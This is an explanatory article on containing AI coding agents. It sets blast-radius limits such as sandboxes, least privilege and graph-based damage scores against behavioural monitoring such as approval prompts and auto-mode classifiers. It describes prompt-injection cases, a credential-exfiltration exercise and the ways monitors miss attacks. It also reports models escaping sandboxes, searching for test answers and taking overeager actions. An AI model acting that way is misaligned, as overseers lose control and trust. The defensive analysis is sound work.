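# Monitoring an AI agent versus limiting its blast radius

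## Two ways to limit the harm an AI agent can do

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output can edit files, run commands on a computer and send requests to other services. Unlike a chatbot, which can only give bad advice, an agent can therefore do damage directly. Operators can limit that damage by watching what the agent does and stepping in when an action looks harmful, or by restricting in advance what its actions can affect. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an agent's actions could affect if it went wrong, weighted by how bad each effect would be.

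Suppose a coding agent at a small software company can edit the code repository, run terminal commands and log in to a database with a password that a developer left in its configuration. The developer asks it to fix a failing test. The agent concludes that stale records are causing the failure and writes a command to empty the customer table. The developer had a test copy of the database in mind, but the password opens the production database, which holds real customers' records.

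The operator can have each command judged before it runs. The developer might read it in an approval box, or a second model might classify it as safe or unsafe. This works if the judge recognises a harmful command, which is hard because the same command can be routine against a test database and ruinous against the production one. The operator can also limit the agent's access before the session begins, by giving it a password that opens only the test database and blocking the network route from its machine to the production server. Then, if the agent runs a command that empties a table, a script can rebuild the table, even if nobody recognised the command as harmful. However, the agent can no longer do legitimate work on the production database either.

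### The parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it context, executes its tool calls and applies rules to them. The tools are the functions the model can call, such as a terminal, a web browser or an email client. Many tools need a credential, which is a secret such as a password, token or key that lets anyone who holds it, including a thief, act with certain permissions.

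In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model the task, the history so far and a description of the tools. The model returns a request, such as running a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the history and sends everything back. An operator who wants to judge actions can make the harness hold each request until a person or a classifier has reviewed it. To limit the agent's reach, the operator mostly restricts the machine where the command runs and the accounts it can use.

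The usual way to restrict an agent on the machine where it runs is a sandbox, an execution environment that limits a program's access to files, processes and networks. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, these limits also apply to every program the agent starts, such as a package manager or a test runner, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Egress control is the part of this setup that restricts outgoing traffic by setting which outside destinations the sandboxed program may contact and what it may send them.

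A permission allows a particular account to perform a particular operation on a particular resource, such as reading the customer table. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate it with a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have access to nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the next request is to summarise the issue, the right permissions change. A developer cannot list an agent's permissions once, as they can for a phone app, because the agent's task is not known until the user types it.

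### Where failures come from

Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

Misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, describes a scenario in which an agent installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

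Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers do not expect better models to remove the problem. They write that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to block.

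Outside attackers can use conventional methods against the software around the model. They can also use prompt injection, planting instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in which outside content influences the agent although its source has no right to direct it. At the coding company, an attacker could hide a line in a software library's documentation telling any agent that reads it to send the contents of the configuration file to a certain web address. The attacker then only has to wait for a developer to ask the agent to use the library. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such a flaw in GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, in which text in project files led the agent to execute an attacker's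 commands during routine work.

Malicious text can also arrive directly, through the user's own prompt, and the user may be innocent. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's engineers concluded that the model's defences had nothing to detect, since the instruction came from the user, and that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

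Operators cannot simply forbid agents to follow instructions they come across, because agents need to act on some outside text to do their jobs. Tool documentation is outside text meant to change what an agent does, and an agent may rightly decide to check a related bug report after reading one. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to that of programs that load new code while they run. Web browsers handle this by tracking where each script came from and confining it, but agents lack a reliable equivalent of either measure.

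How often prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% per model. The survey cites evaluations of coding agents with rates of 50 to 80%. The competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and met criteria for concealment, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

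### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic's post splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. In its simplest form, risk is the product of the two. For an agent that can fail in several ways, one adds up the products:

R = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

Here each p is the likelihood of one kind of failure over some period, and each D is the damage that it would cause.

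As an invented example, suppose that the coding agent issues a command to empty the customer table once a year on average, and that losing the production table costs the company $500,000. The expected loss is then $500,000 a year. A reviewer who stops nine in ten such commands reduces it to $50,000. A password that opens only the test copy, which takes $500 worth of staff time to rebuild, reduces it to $500 without stopping any commands. Using both reduces it to $50, provided that no single event defeats both controls. The restricted password does not reduce the chance that the agent posts the company's source code on a public website, so that risk adds separately to the expected loss and needs its own limit.

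Monitoring, like training the model to behave better, mainly reduces the likelihood of a failure, while containment mainly reduces the damage. The division is approximate. A monitor that halts an agent after it has deleted three files out of a thousand reduces the damage of a failure already under way. Containment can also make some failures impossible. For example, nothing inside a sandbox can leak a credential that never enters it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that an attacker cannot hijack an agent into sending email if the agent has no means of sending it. Extra access tends to raise both likelihood and damage, since each new tool can do harm and may also bring in text that an attacker wrote.

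People in the field use the term "blast radius" loosely. Anthropic's engineers present human supervision and containment as two ways to cap the blast radius, and Christodorescu and colleagues list auditing and monitoring among the measures that reduce it. It seems clearer to use the term only for what the agent could affect, and to say that monitoring reduces the chance that a harmful action takes effect.

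Likelihood is also the harder factor to estimate. For careless users and accidental model errors, it resembles an accident rate, which an operator can estimate from experience. Attackers, however, choose their inputs and can keep trying. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that injection succeeds against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases when the attacker has 100 attempts and adapts them. Christodorescu and colleagues make the general point that a rule learned in training holds with some probability, which varies with the input. Even if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the inputs it gets wrong.

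### How "blast radius" came to be used of agents

"Blast radius" first meant the distance over which an explosion does damage. In cloud computing, many customers share one provider's data centres, and engineers in that field borrowed the term for the extent of an outage.

The practice of limiting blast radius predates the term. In March 2008 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divided its data centres into zones that share no power supply or core network, so that a failure in one should leave the others running. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018), on All Things Distributed, says the zones set a firm limit on how far an interruption can spread. It adds that they turned out to limit the damage from software errors as well as power cuts, because AWS could release changes to one zone at a time.

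AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* uses the term "blast radius" in describing a case close to that of the coding agent. On 28 February 2017 an authorised employee, following an established procedure, typed a command to remove a few servers from AWS's storage service, S3. One input was wrong, so the command removed far more. S3 took more than four hours to recover fully, and other services that depended on it also failed. For the first two hours AWS could not update its public status page, because the console for editing it relied on S3. AWS then changed the tool so that it removed servers more slowly and never took a subsystem below its minimum capacity. It also brought forward work on dividing the service into smaller cells "to reduce blast radius". It did not list closer supervision of staff among its remedies.

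By 2019, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a guide for engineers who deliberately break parts of live systems to test how the systems respond, included the heading "Minimize Blast Radius". David Rosenthal extended the idea from outages to break-ins in *Blast Radius* (2021), on DSHR's Blog. His main example is the service that checks everyone's login. After an intruder took over Stanford's in 2013, the university decided it could trust nothing on its network and secretly built a complete replacement. Rosenthal notes that network monitoring has the same weakness, because a monitoring system must see everything to be useful, which makes it a valuable target.

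The programmer Simon Willison was applying the phrase "blast radius" to language models by the end of 2023. *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) advised developers to assume that no fix was coming and that an attacker who could get text into a system could trigger any action the model could take. In the formula, this sets the likelihood at one, so developers can reduce only the damage. By May 2026 the phrase had also appeared in official guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, which recommends isolation and segmentation to limit the blast radius when an agent fails.

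### Anthropic's distinction

In a post published later the same month, Anthropic's engineers distinguish supervising what an agent does from supervising what it is able to do. As an example of the first approach, they describe how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well have been harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The second approach uses sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one) and egress controls. Anthropic says that it has put most of its engineering effort into this approach, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there too.

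OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its documentation for Codex, where the sandbox and the approval policy are separate settings. The sandbox determines which files the agent can change and whether its commands can use the network, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. The agent usually asks when a task requires something outside the sandbox. A person then decides whether to keep the limit for that action, and a careless approval widens the blast radius.

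The six agencies and Anthropic agree on the distinction but disagree about how much access an agent should have. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. Anthropic writes that its own developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier. It argues that agents have become so useful that refusing them access also has serious downsides, and that the engineering task is therefore to cap the damage they can do.

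## Blast radius: what an agent's actions can reach

An agent's blast radius is everything its actions could affect, weighted by harm. It does not depend on why the agent goes wrong, so an engineer working it out assumes the failure has already happened and traces what the agent could damage. The coding agent's radius included the production database from the day a developer left the password in its configuration, whether or not the agent ever used it.

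People easily confuse blast radius with attack surface and failure domain. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can feed something into a system, such as the web pages and emails an agent reads. It affects how likely a failure is, while the blast radius is how much damage a failure can do. An agent that browses the whole web but can write only to a scratch folder has a large attack surface and a small blast radius. A failure domain is the part of a system that stops working when one component breaks. If the coding agent crashes, no other service goes down, so its failure domain is tiny, but its blast radius is large because with the production password it could wreck the company's records.

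Autonomy is also distinct from blast radius. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes in its glossary between an agent's action space (the tools, permissions and systems within its reach) and its autonomy (how far it acts without human intervention). An agent that pauses for approval at every step has little autonomy, but if its account can delete the database, one mistaken approval is enough for it to do so. Blast radius is close to action space, with weights and indirect effects added.

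An agent's blast radius has to cover what it could do over a whole session, not just the severity of a single action, because, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns, actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

### Access on paper, in practice and through others

An agent's effective access is what it can actually do while running, which may be more or less than its access on paper, the access granted by its configuration and policy documents. The coding agent's role description might mention only the repository, while the forgotten password also gives it access to the database. A policy might also grant access to a server that a firewall blocks. Effective access can change during a session, because a file the agent opens may contain a key to another system.

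Transitive reach covers resources that the agent cannot access directly but can affect through a service, a person or another agent. Suppose a company's build system compiles whatever is in the repository and installs the result on the production servers. An agent that can only edit the repository can run code in production by committing it. A reviewer who checked the agent's permissions one at a time would miss this, because none of them grants access to production.

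In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) describes a similar gap that he calls gatekeeping. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

### Adding up what an agent can reach

The simplest formal version treats resources as points in a graph and adds up the weights of all the points within reach. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, use it for stolen credentials, but it carries over to agents. In their graph, an arrow from one service to another means that whoever compromises the first can obtain credentials for the second. The score is

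BR(x) = Σ w(v), summed over every v in Reach(x)

Here x is the compromised starting point, Reach(x) is the set of services reachable from x by following any number of arrows, and w(v) is the weight of service v. For an agent, x is the agent itself, and an arrow can stand for any way of affecting something. Each resource counts once, however many paths lead to it.

As an example, suppose that an engineer weights the coding agent's surroundings on a rough scale, where 1 is a nuisance and 10 is a severe loss:

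| Resource | How the agent reaches it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Directly | 1 |
| Issue tracker | Directly | 1 |
| Package proxy (fetches software libraries) | Directly | 1 |
| Build system | Directly | 2 |
| Production database | Through the build system | 10 |
| Backups | Through the production database | 10 |

The total is 25, but the resources the agent touches directly account for only 5. The other 20 depend on the link between the build system and the database. If the company requires independent approval at that link, the agent can no longer reach the database or the backups on its own, and the radius falls to 5. Removing the issue tracker instead would reduce the radius only from 25 to 24. The backups offer less protection than they seem to, since an agent that gets into the database can destroy them as well.

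The radius is 5 only if the approver blocks every harmful request. If the approver lets through one in ten, the expected radius for a single attempt is 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7. Similarly, the package proxy's weight of 1 is correct only if the proxy cannot carry data out, and some services on an allowlist can.

Taipale and Lainio also calculate an expected score by multiplying each starting point's score by the probability that an attacker compromises it within a chosen period, then adding up the results. A service reachable from several starting points counts several times, so the sum is an upper limit on the expected damage. Their model covers only credentials, not software flaws, and the user has to supply the probabilities.

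They tested the score as a design tool in 230 small artificial cases, comparing two methods: choosing the boundaries between groups of services before the credential structure, and choosing both together. The joint method gave a lower score in 195 cases, so the score can separate better designs from worse ones, given its inputs. The tests did not address whether it predicts losses from real break-ins, because the risk figures were synthetic.

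### A ceiling that sub-agents inherit

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate further. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a scheme in which software outside the model tracks how much damage each agent in such a chain could still do:

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

Here pᵢ is the agent at position i in the chain, which starts with the human user, p₀. S(pᵢ) is the agent's scope, and R(S(pᵢ)) is the set of resources in that scope. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. β_max is the agent's ceiling, and β_consumed is the part of the budget that the chain has already used. The sign ∩ means that a resource must meet both conditions, so the result contains only the resources that the agent is allowed to use and whose scores fit within the remaining budget.

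Muruaga proves that a sub-agent's list never contains anything that is missing from its parent's:

BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)

A sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the needs of its own role, so delegation can remove resources but never add them. Delegation also cannot raise the budget ceiling. The sub-agent's usage starts at the amount its parent has already used and can only increase, so it never has more budget left than its parent had. Any action that fits within the sub-agent's remaining budget would therefore have fit within its parent's. The same argument applies at each further delegation.

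Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a production database. The suggested default lowers the ceiling by 30% at each delegation. If an agent starts with a ceiling of 1 and has used none of it, any one of the five fits under it. Its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7, so only the document or the calendar entry fits. After three delegations the ceiling is 0.343, and only the calendar entry fits.

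The theorem requires scores that are the same throughout the chain and a budget counter that no agent can tamper with. The theorem allows the radius to stay the same at every step, so any shrinkage comes from the settings. Muruaga tested the software on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations, and it gave the expected answer in all of them. This is good evidence that the software follows its own rules, but all the tests were synthetic and the proofs have not been machine-checked.

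The theorem and the formula each have a gap that matters in practice. The theorem covers only a single chain, so an agent that starts ten sub-agents at once could multiply the damage unless they all share one counter. The formula lists only resources in the agent's granted scope. In the earlier example, it would omit the production database, so whoever scored the build system would have to remember to include the damage it can pass on.

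### Estimating the radius of one action

An operator may also want the radius of a particular action before allowing it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, a system in which a language model proposes repairs to a failing online service and a simulator predicts their side effects. The estimate is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a), summed over every s in N₃(t)

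Here a is the proposed repair, such as restarting a service, and t is the service it targets. N₃(t) is the set of services within three steps of t in the dependency graph. The weight w(s) is the traffic that service s receives, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s | a) is the probability that the repair degrades s.

To estimate that probability, GuardedAct replays recent measurements in a simplified copy of the system and applies the repair there. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. The "probability" is the share of the simulated period that the service spends degraded. The three-step limit comes from a pilot study in which effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation.

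Cai and colleagues introduced five kinds of fault into a test version of a social network and ran 100 trials of each. When the model's repairs ran unchecked, they degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. With GuardedAct the figure was 5.2%, and people had to review 35% of the proposed actions. Restricting the model to five predefined types of repair, without any simulation, reduced the figure to 14.2%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement.

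GuardedAct's weights reflect the harm from outages better than the harm from data loss. A backup store receives hardly any requests, so its weight would be close to zero, even though losing it could ruin the company. The system also assumes a complete dependency graph, which its designers acknowledge may not exist where services change quickly.

### Reversibility, rate and duration

Two agents with access to the same resource can pose very different dangers. For example, two agents might both have access to a table of 100,000 customer records. One can delete ten records a minute, and deleted records go to a recycle bin. If somebody notices after an hour, the company can restore all 600 deleted records. The other can permanently delete 10,000 records a minute, which empties the table in ten minutes. A graph that gives the database a weight of 10 does not distinguish between these agents.

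GuardedAct takes reversibility into account when it decides whether a repair needs human review:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) · (1 − r(a))

RC is the confidence that operators can undo the repair safely, B_max is the largest radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r(a) is a reversibility score for the type of action. Undoing a configuration change scores 0.90, and restarting a service scores 0.10. By default, a repair runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6.

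Under this formula, a configuration rollback always scores at least 0.9, so it runs automatically however large its estimated radius is. A restart runs automatically only if its estimated radius is at most about 44% of the largest among the proposals for the same incident, so a restart that would disturb almost nothing still goes to a person if the alternatives would disturb even less.

It is also unclear how to combine irreversibility with other measures of harm. Muruaga's default score is a weighted average, with 40% for the number of people and systems affected, 40% for irreversibility and 20% for the sensitivity of the data. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the highest of its scores for confidentiality, irreversibility and the spread of the effects. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of one employee's notes, which scores 1 for irreversibility and 0.1 for everything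 else. The weighted average is 0.46 and the maximum is 1. Using the maximum gives a permanent loss a high score even when it affects few people, but losing one file permanently then scores the same as losing all of them. An organisation that cares about both permanence and reach probably needs to keep the scores separate.

Reversibility also depends on how long an action takes to undo, which Muruaga compares with how soon the organisation needs the system back. For a hospital that needs its patient records today, a deletion that takes a week to undo is close to permanent.

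An agent can do damage just by acting too fast. Shi and colleagues discuss reports from December 2025 about the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent built into its operating system. Users asked the agent to buy tickets and flash-sale items, and it tapped the screen so quickly that WeChat's and Alipay's fraud controls flagged it as a bot and froze the users' accounts. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and no single tap did any harm. A list of the apps it could reach would not have revealed the danger, but a limit on taps per second could have prevented it. For this reason, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* includes rate limits and spending caps among its layers of containment, alongside restrictions on files and networks.

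The longer a harmful run continues, the more damage it can do. For repeated actions on one resource, a rough upper limit on the damage is the rate of actions multiplied by the duration and the harm per action, minus any harm the operator can undo in time.

### Hard cases

The definition is straightforward to apply to files and databases, but harder when an action works through other agents, people or information.

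Parisel's paper covers agents that influence each other. He draws an arrow from one agent to another if their combined access spans enough of the organisation and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

His blast radius measures how widely those actions are spread across the organisation. For two actions a and b it is

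d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. An agent's radius is the largest distance between any two of its actions. In Parisel's worked example, an agent can write wire transfers and add items to an approval queue. Both belong to the finance department, so the agent's direct radius is about 0.055. A second agent reads the queue and can access an engineering file that describes a software release. Counting the first agent's influence over the second raises the first agent's radius to about 0.219, roughly four times its direct radius.

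In the same example, one agent requests a release and also writes the report that the approving agent relies on. The requester cannot grant the approval, but it can influence the decision, so the approval in the coding example has to be independent. If the approver sees only the agent's own account of what a build will do, the approval only partly blocks the agent's access to the database.

Parisel assumes that any message channel works in both directions, since a reply can contain malicious instructions. This is cautious, but if agents can all message each other, directly or through intermediaries, and their links all pass the threshold, they all get the same effective autonomy, and the measure can't be used to identify the most dangerous one. The measure also treats reading a resource and deleting it alike. Parisel offers the worked example but no empirical test.

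Taken literally, the same reasoning makes people part of the graph. An agent that can email the database administrator might persuade them to delete the database, so its radius would include the administrator's permissions. Nearly every agent that can write to staff would then reach the whole company. It seems more useful to give the link a probability. The probability is a guess, but omitting the link assumes it is zero. If there is a one in twenty chance that the administrator would act on a harmful request without checking it, the database and the backups add 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected radius rather than 20.

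Long-term memory extends an agent's reach into future sessions. Many agents save notes and load them later, so an attacker who gets a malicious instruction into those notes can influence every session that reads them. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, compares such an entry to a backdoor. The saved memory therefore needs its own place in the graph, with arrows to every session that will read it. The graph in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) includes long-term memory as a separate element, along with tools, goals and actions. Limits that reset with each session do not cover this route. In one of Muruaga's own attack tests, an agent read confidential data in one session and sent it out in another, and the system allowed it.

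A leak leaves the original data intact, so a weight based on the cost of restoring the database would not include the harm from a leak. That harm is also permanent, because nobody can make a recipient forget the data. The database therefore needs separate weights for disclosure and destruction.

Adding up the weights of separate resources also fails to capture the risk of leaks, which require both access to confidential data and a way to send it out. Muruaga's system uses a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending an external message. On 544 data-stealing cases from InjecAgent, a public test set, it blocked every attack. The test assumed that the model had already obeyed the attacker, so the result does not depend on the model's resistance. The list did little against harmful actions that need only one permitted step, and 60.4% of those still succeeded.

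### Subjective weights and missing paths

A sceptic could say these formulas give guesses false precision. Nobody can measure whether a production database deserves a weight of 10 or 50, and the most important path may be missing from the diagram.

Many decisions do not depend on the exact weights, even though the weights are a matter of judgement. If no weight is negative, removing a path never increases the total. Requiring approval between the build system and the database therefore reduces the radius whether the database has a weight of 3 or 300. Muruaga's theorem also holds for any consistent scores. The weights matter when a company can afford only one of two controls that protect different things. An engineer can then repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of weights and see whether the preferred control changes. If it does, the company has to decide which loss it fears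 more, as it would have had to without the formula.

Missing paths are more serious, because they always make the estimate too low. Suppose a developer once saved a key to the backup store in the code repository. After the company adds its approval step, the graph shows a radius of 5, but the true figure is 15 because the agent can still reach the backups. In an example from Taipale and Lainio, two services in one group accept login credentials issued by a service in another, so an attacker who takes over the issuer can enter both. A map of ordinary traffic between the groups would not show that route.

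A small gap in the list of forbidden combinations can let attacks through. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, the success rate of the data-stealing attacks rose from 0 to 39.9%.

Taipale and Lainio recommend solving several plausible graphs when the true one is uncertain, which helps with doubtful paths but not with paths that nobody has thought of. The best reply to the objection is to treat the calculated radius as a minimum and block connections by default, so that a path missing from the map is more likely to be closed. If the backup store accepts connections only from the database server, the forgotten key is useless on the agent's machine. The graph then only needs to include the connections that the company has deliberately opened. That list is much shorter, but someone still has to keep it current.

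## Behavioural monitoring: what watching an agent can detect

Even after a company closes every unneeded connection, an agent can do harm with the access its task requires. The coding agent has to edit the repository, so restricting its permissions will not stop it from committing a harmful change there. Catching that change requires behavioural monitoring, in which a person or a program observes the agent's actions, written reasoning or sequences of steps and judges whether they are acceptable.

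### Kinds of monitor

Monitors differ in what they examine, when they act and who does the judging.

The narrowest monitors examine one action at a time, such as a command the agent is about to run. They can detect a command that would be harmful in almost any setting, like one that erases a whole disk. A sequence monitor reviews the whole run so far, so it can also detect harm that is only visible across several steps, as when an agent opens a customer file and then posts a file on a public website. Chain-of-thought monitoring reads the reasoning the model writes as it works, which may mention a harmful plan before the agent acts on it.

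A monitor that checks actions before they run can prevent harm altogether, but the agent has to wait for each check. A monitor that runs alongside the agent causes no delay, but some harmful actions may take effect before anyone stops the agent. A review after the run cannot prevent harm during that run, but reviewers have the complete record and can take as long as they like.

The judge can be a person, a second model or a set of fixed rules. Fixed rules take little compute and are predictable, but they can express only a small part of what developers want to forbid. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the permission rules built into the tool. An automated classifier estimated that permission rules could cover 16.6% of the written ones, and human annotators' labels suggest that this estimate is too high.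 The classifier tended to count a written rule as covered if the rule named a command or file that could be blocked, even when a permission rule could not express the full condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission rules do not inspect.

Every monitor also needs a view of the agent's activity, and strict isolation can block that view. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that customers' security software cannot inspect. Administrators can retrieve event logs later, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

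Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors combine these features in several ways:

| Monitor | What it examines | When it acts | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's permission prompts | One action | Before the action runs | The user |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Before the action runs | Fixed rules, then a model |
| OpenAI's trajectory monitor | The whole run so far | During the run | An automated monitor, then the user |
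| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring | Reasoning, actions and sequences | During the run | An automated monitor, then staff |
| OpenAI's retrospective reviews | Reasoning, actions and final outputs | Afterwards | Researchers with automated tools |

### Human approval

With Claude Code's permission prompts, a person judges individual actions. Users approved 93% of these prompts when Anthropic first reported the rate and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. Plans come up occasionally and describe decisions the user probably cares about, while permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

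Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how many harmful actions people let through. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review what it let through would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

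A careful engineer guarding a live system would probably do better than these testers, who were working on somebody else's project in a test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier.

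Many users have stopped relying on permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about terminal commands.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new users. In Anthropic's usage data, they automatically approve actions about twice as often, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study of how people use agents, says that new users automatically approve about 20% of sessions from start to finish. It adds that experienced users do not intervene much more often, so the extra interruptions may not make up for the checks they skip. Users also have to notice that the agent is going off course to interrupt it at the right moment, and this becomes harder as its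 commands grow more complicated or several agents run at once.

People can give each approval request more attention when there are fewer of them. Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, argues in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that requiring approval for every action on a live system makes agents nearly useless in an emergency. He would let agents run read-only queries within an approved scope and require human approval only for actions that are irreversible or have a large blast radius. Anthropic reduced the number of approval prompts by running commands in a sandbox, then built auto mode to evaluate actions that would otherwise need a person's approval.

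### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector that scans tool output, such as a web page, for planted instructions and attaches a warning if it finds any. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading or searching files. Edits inside the project folder also go through, because the developer can review them later in the version history. Terminal commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that can block them. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, since commands it covers would bypass the classifier.

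The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and left out the tool results so that instructions planted in them could not reach it. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the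 fewest of these, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic measured the system on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, used to count harmless actions the system blocked by mistake. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data, many of them disguised.

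| Measure | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so given sampling error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. These are also cases that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on harm that people overlook.

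In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the repository's shared history. The same mistake could occur with the coding agent. If the developer asks it to reset the test data, a command to empty the customer table appears authorised, and nothing in the request shows that the password opens the production database.

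Later tests found lower miss rates, but on different material. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

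A comparison of real use also favoured auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

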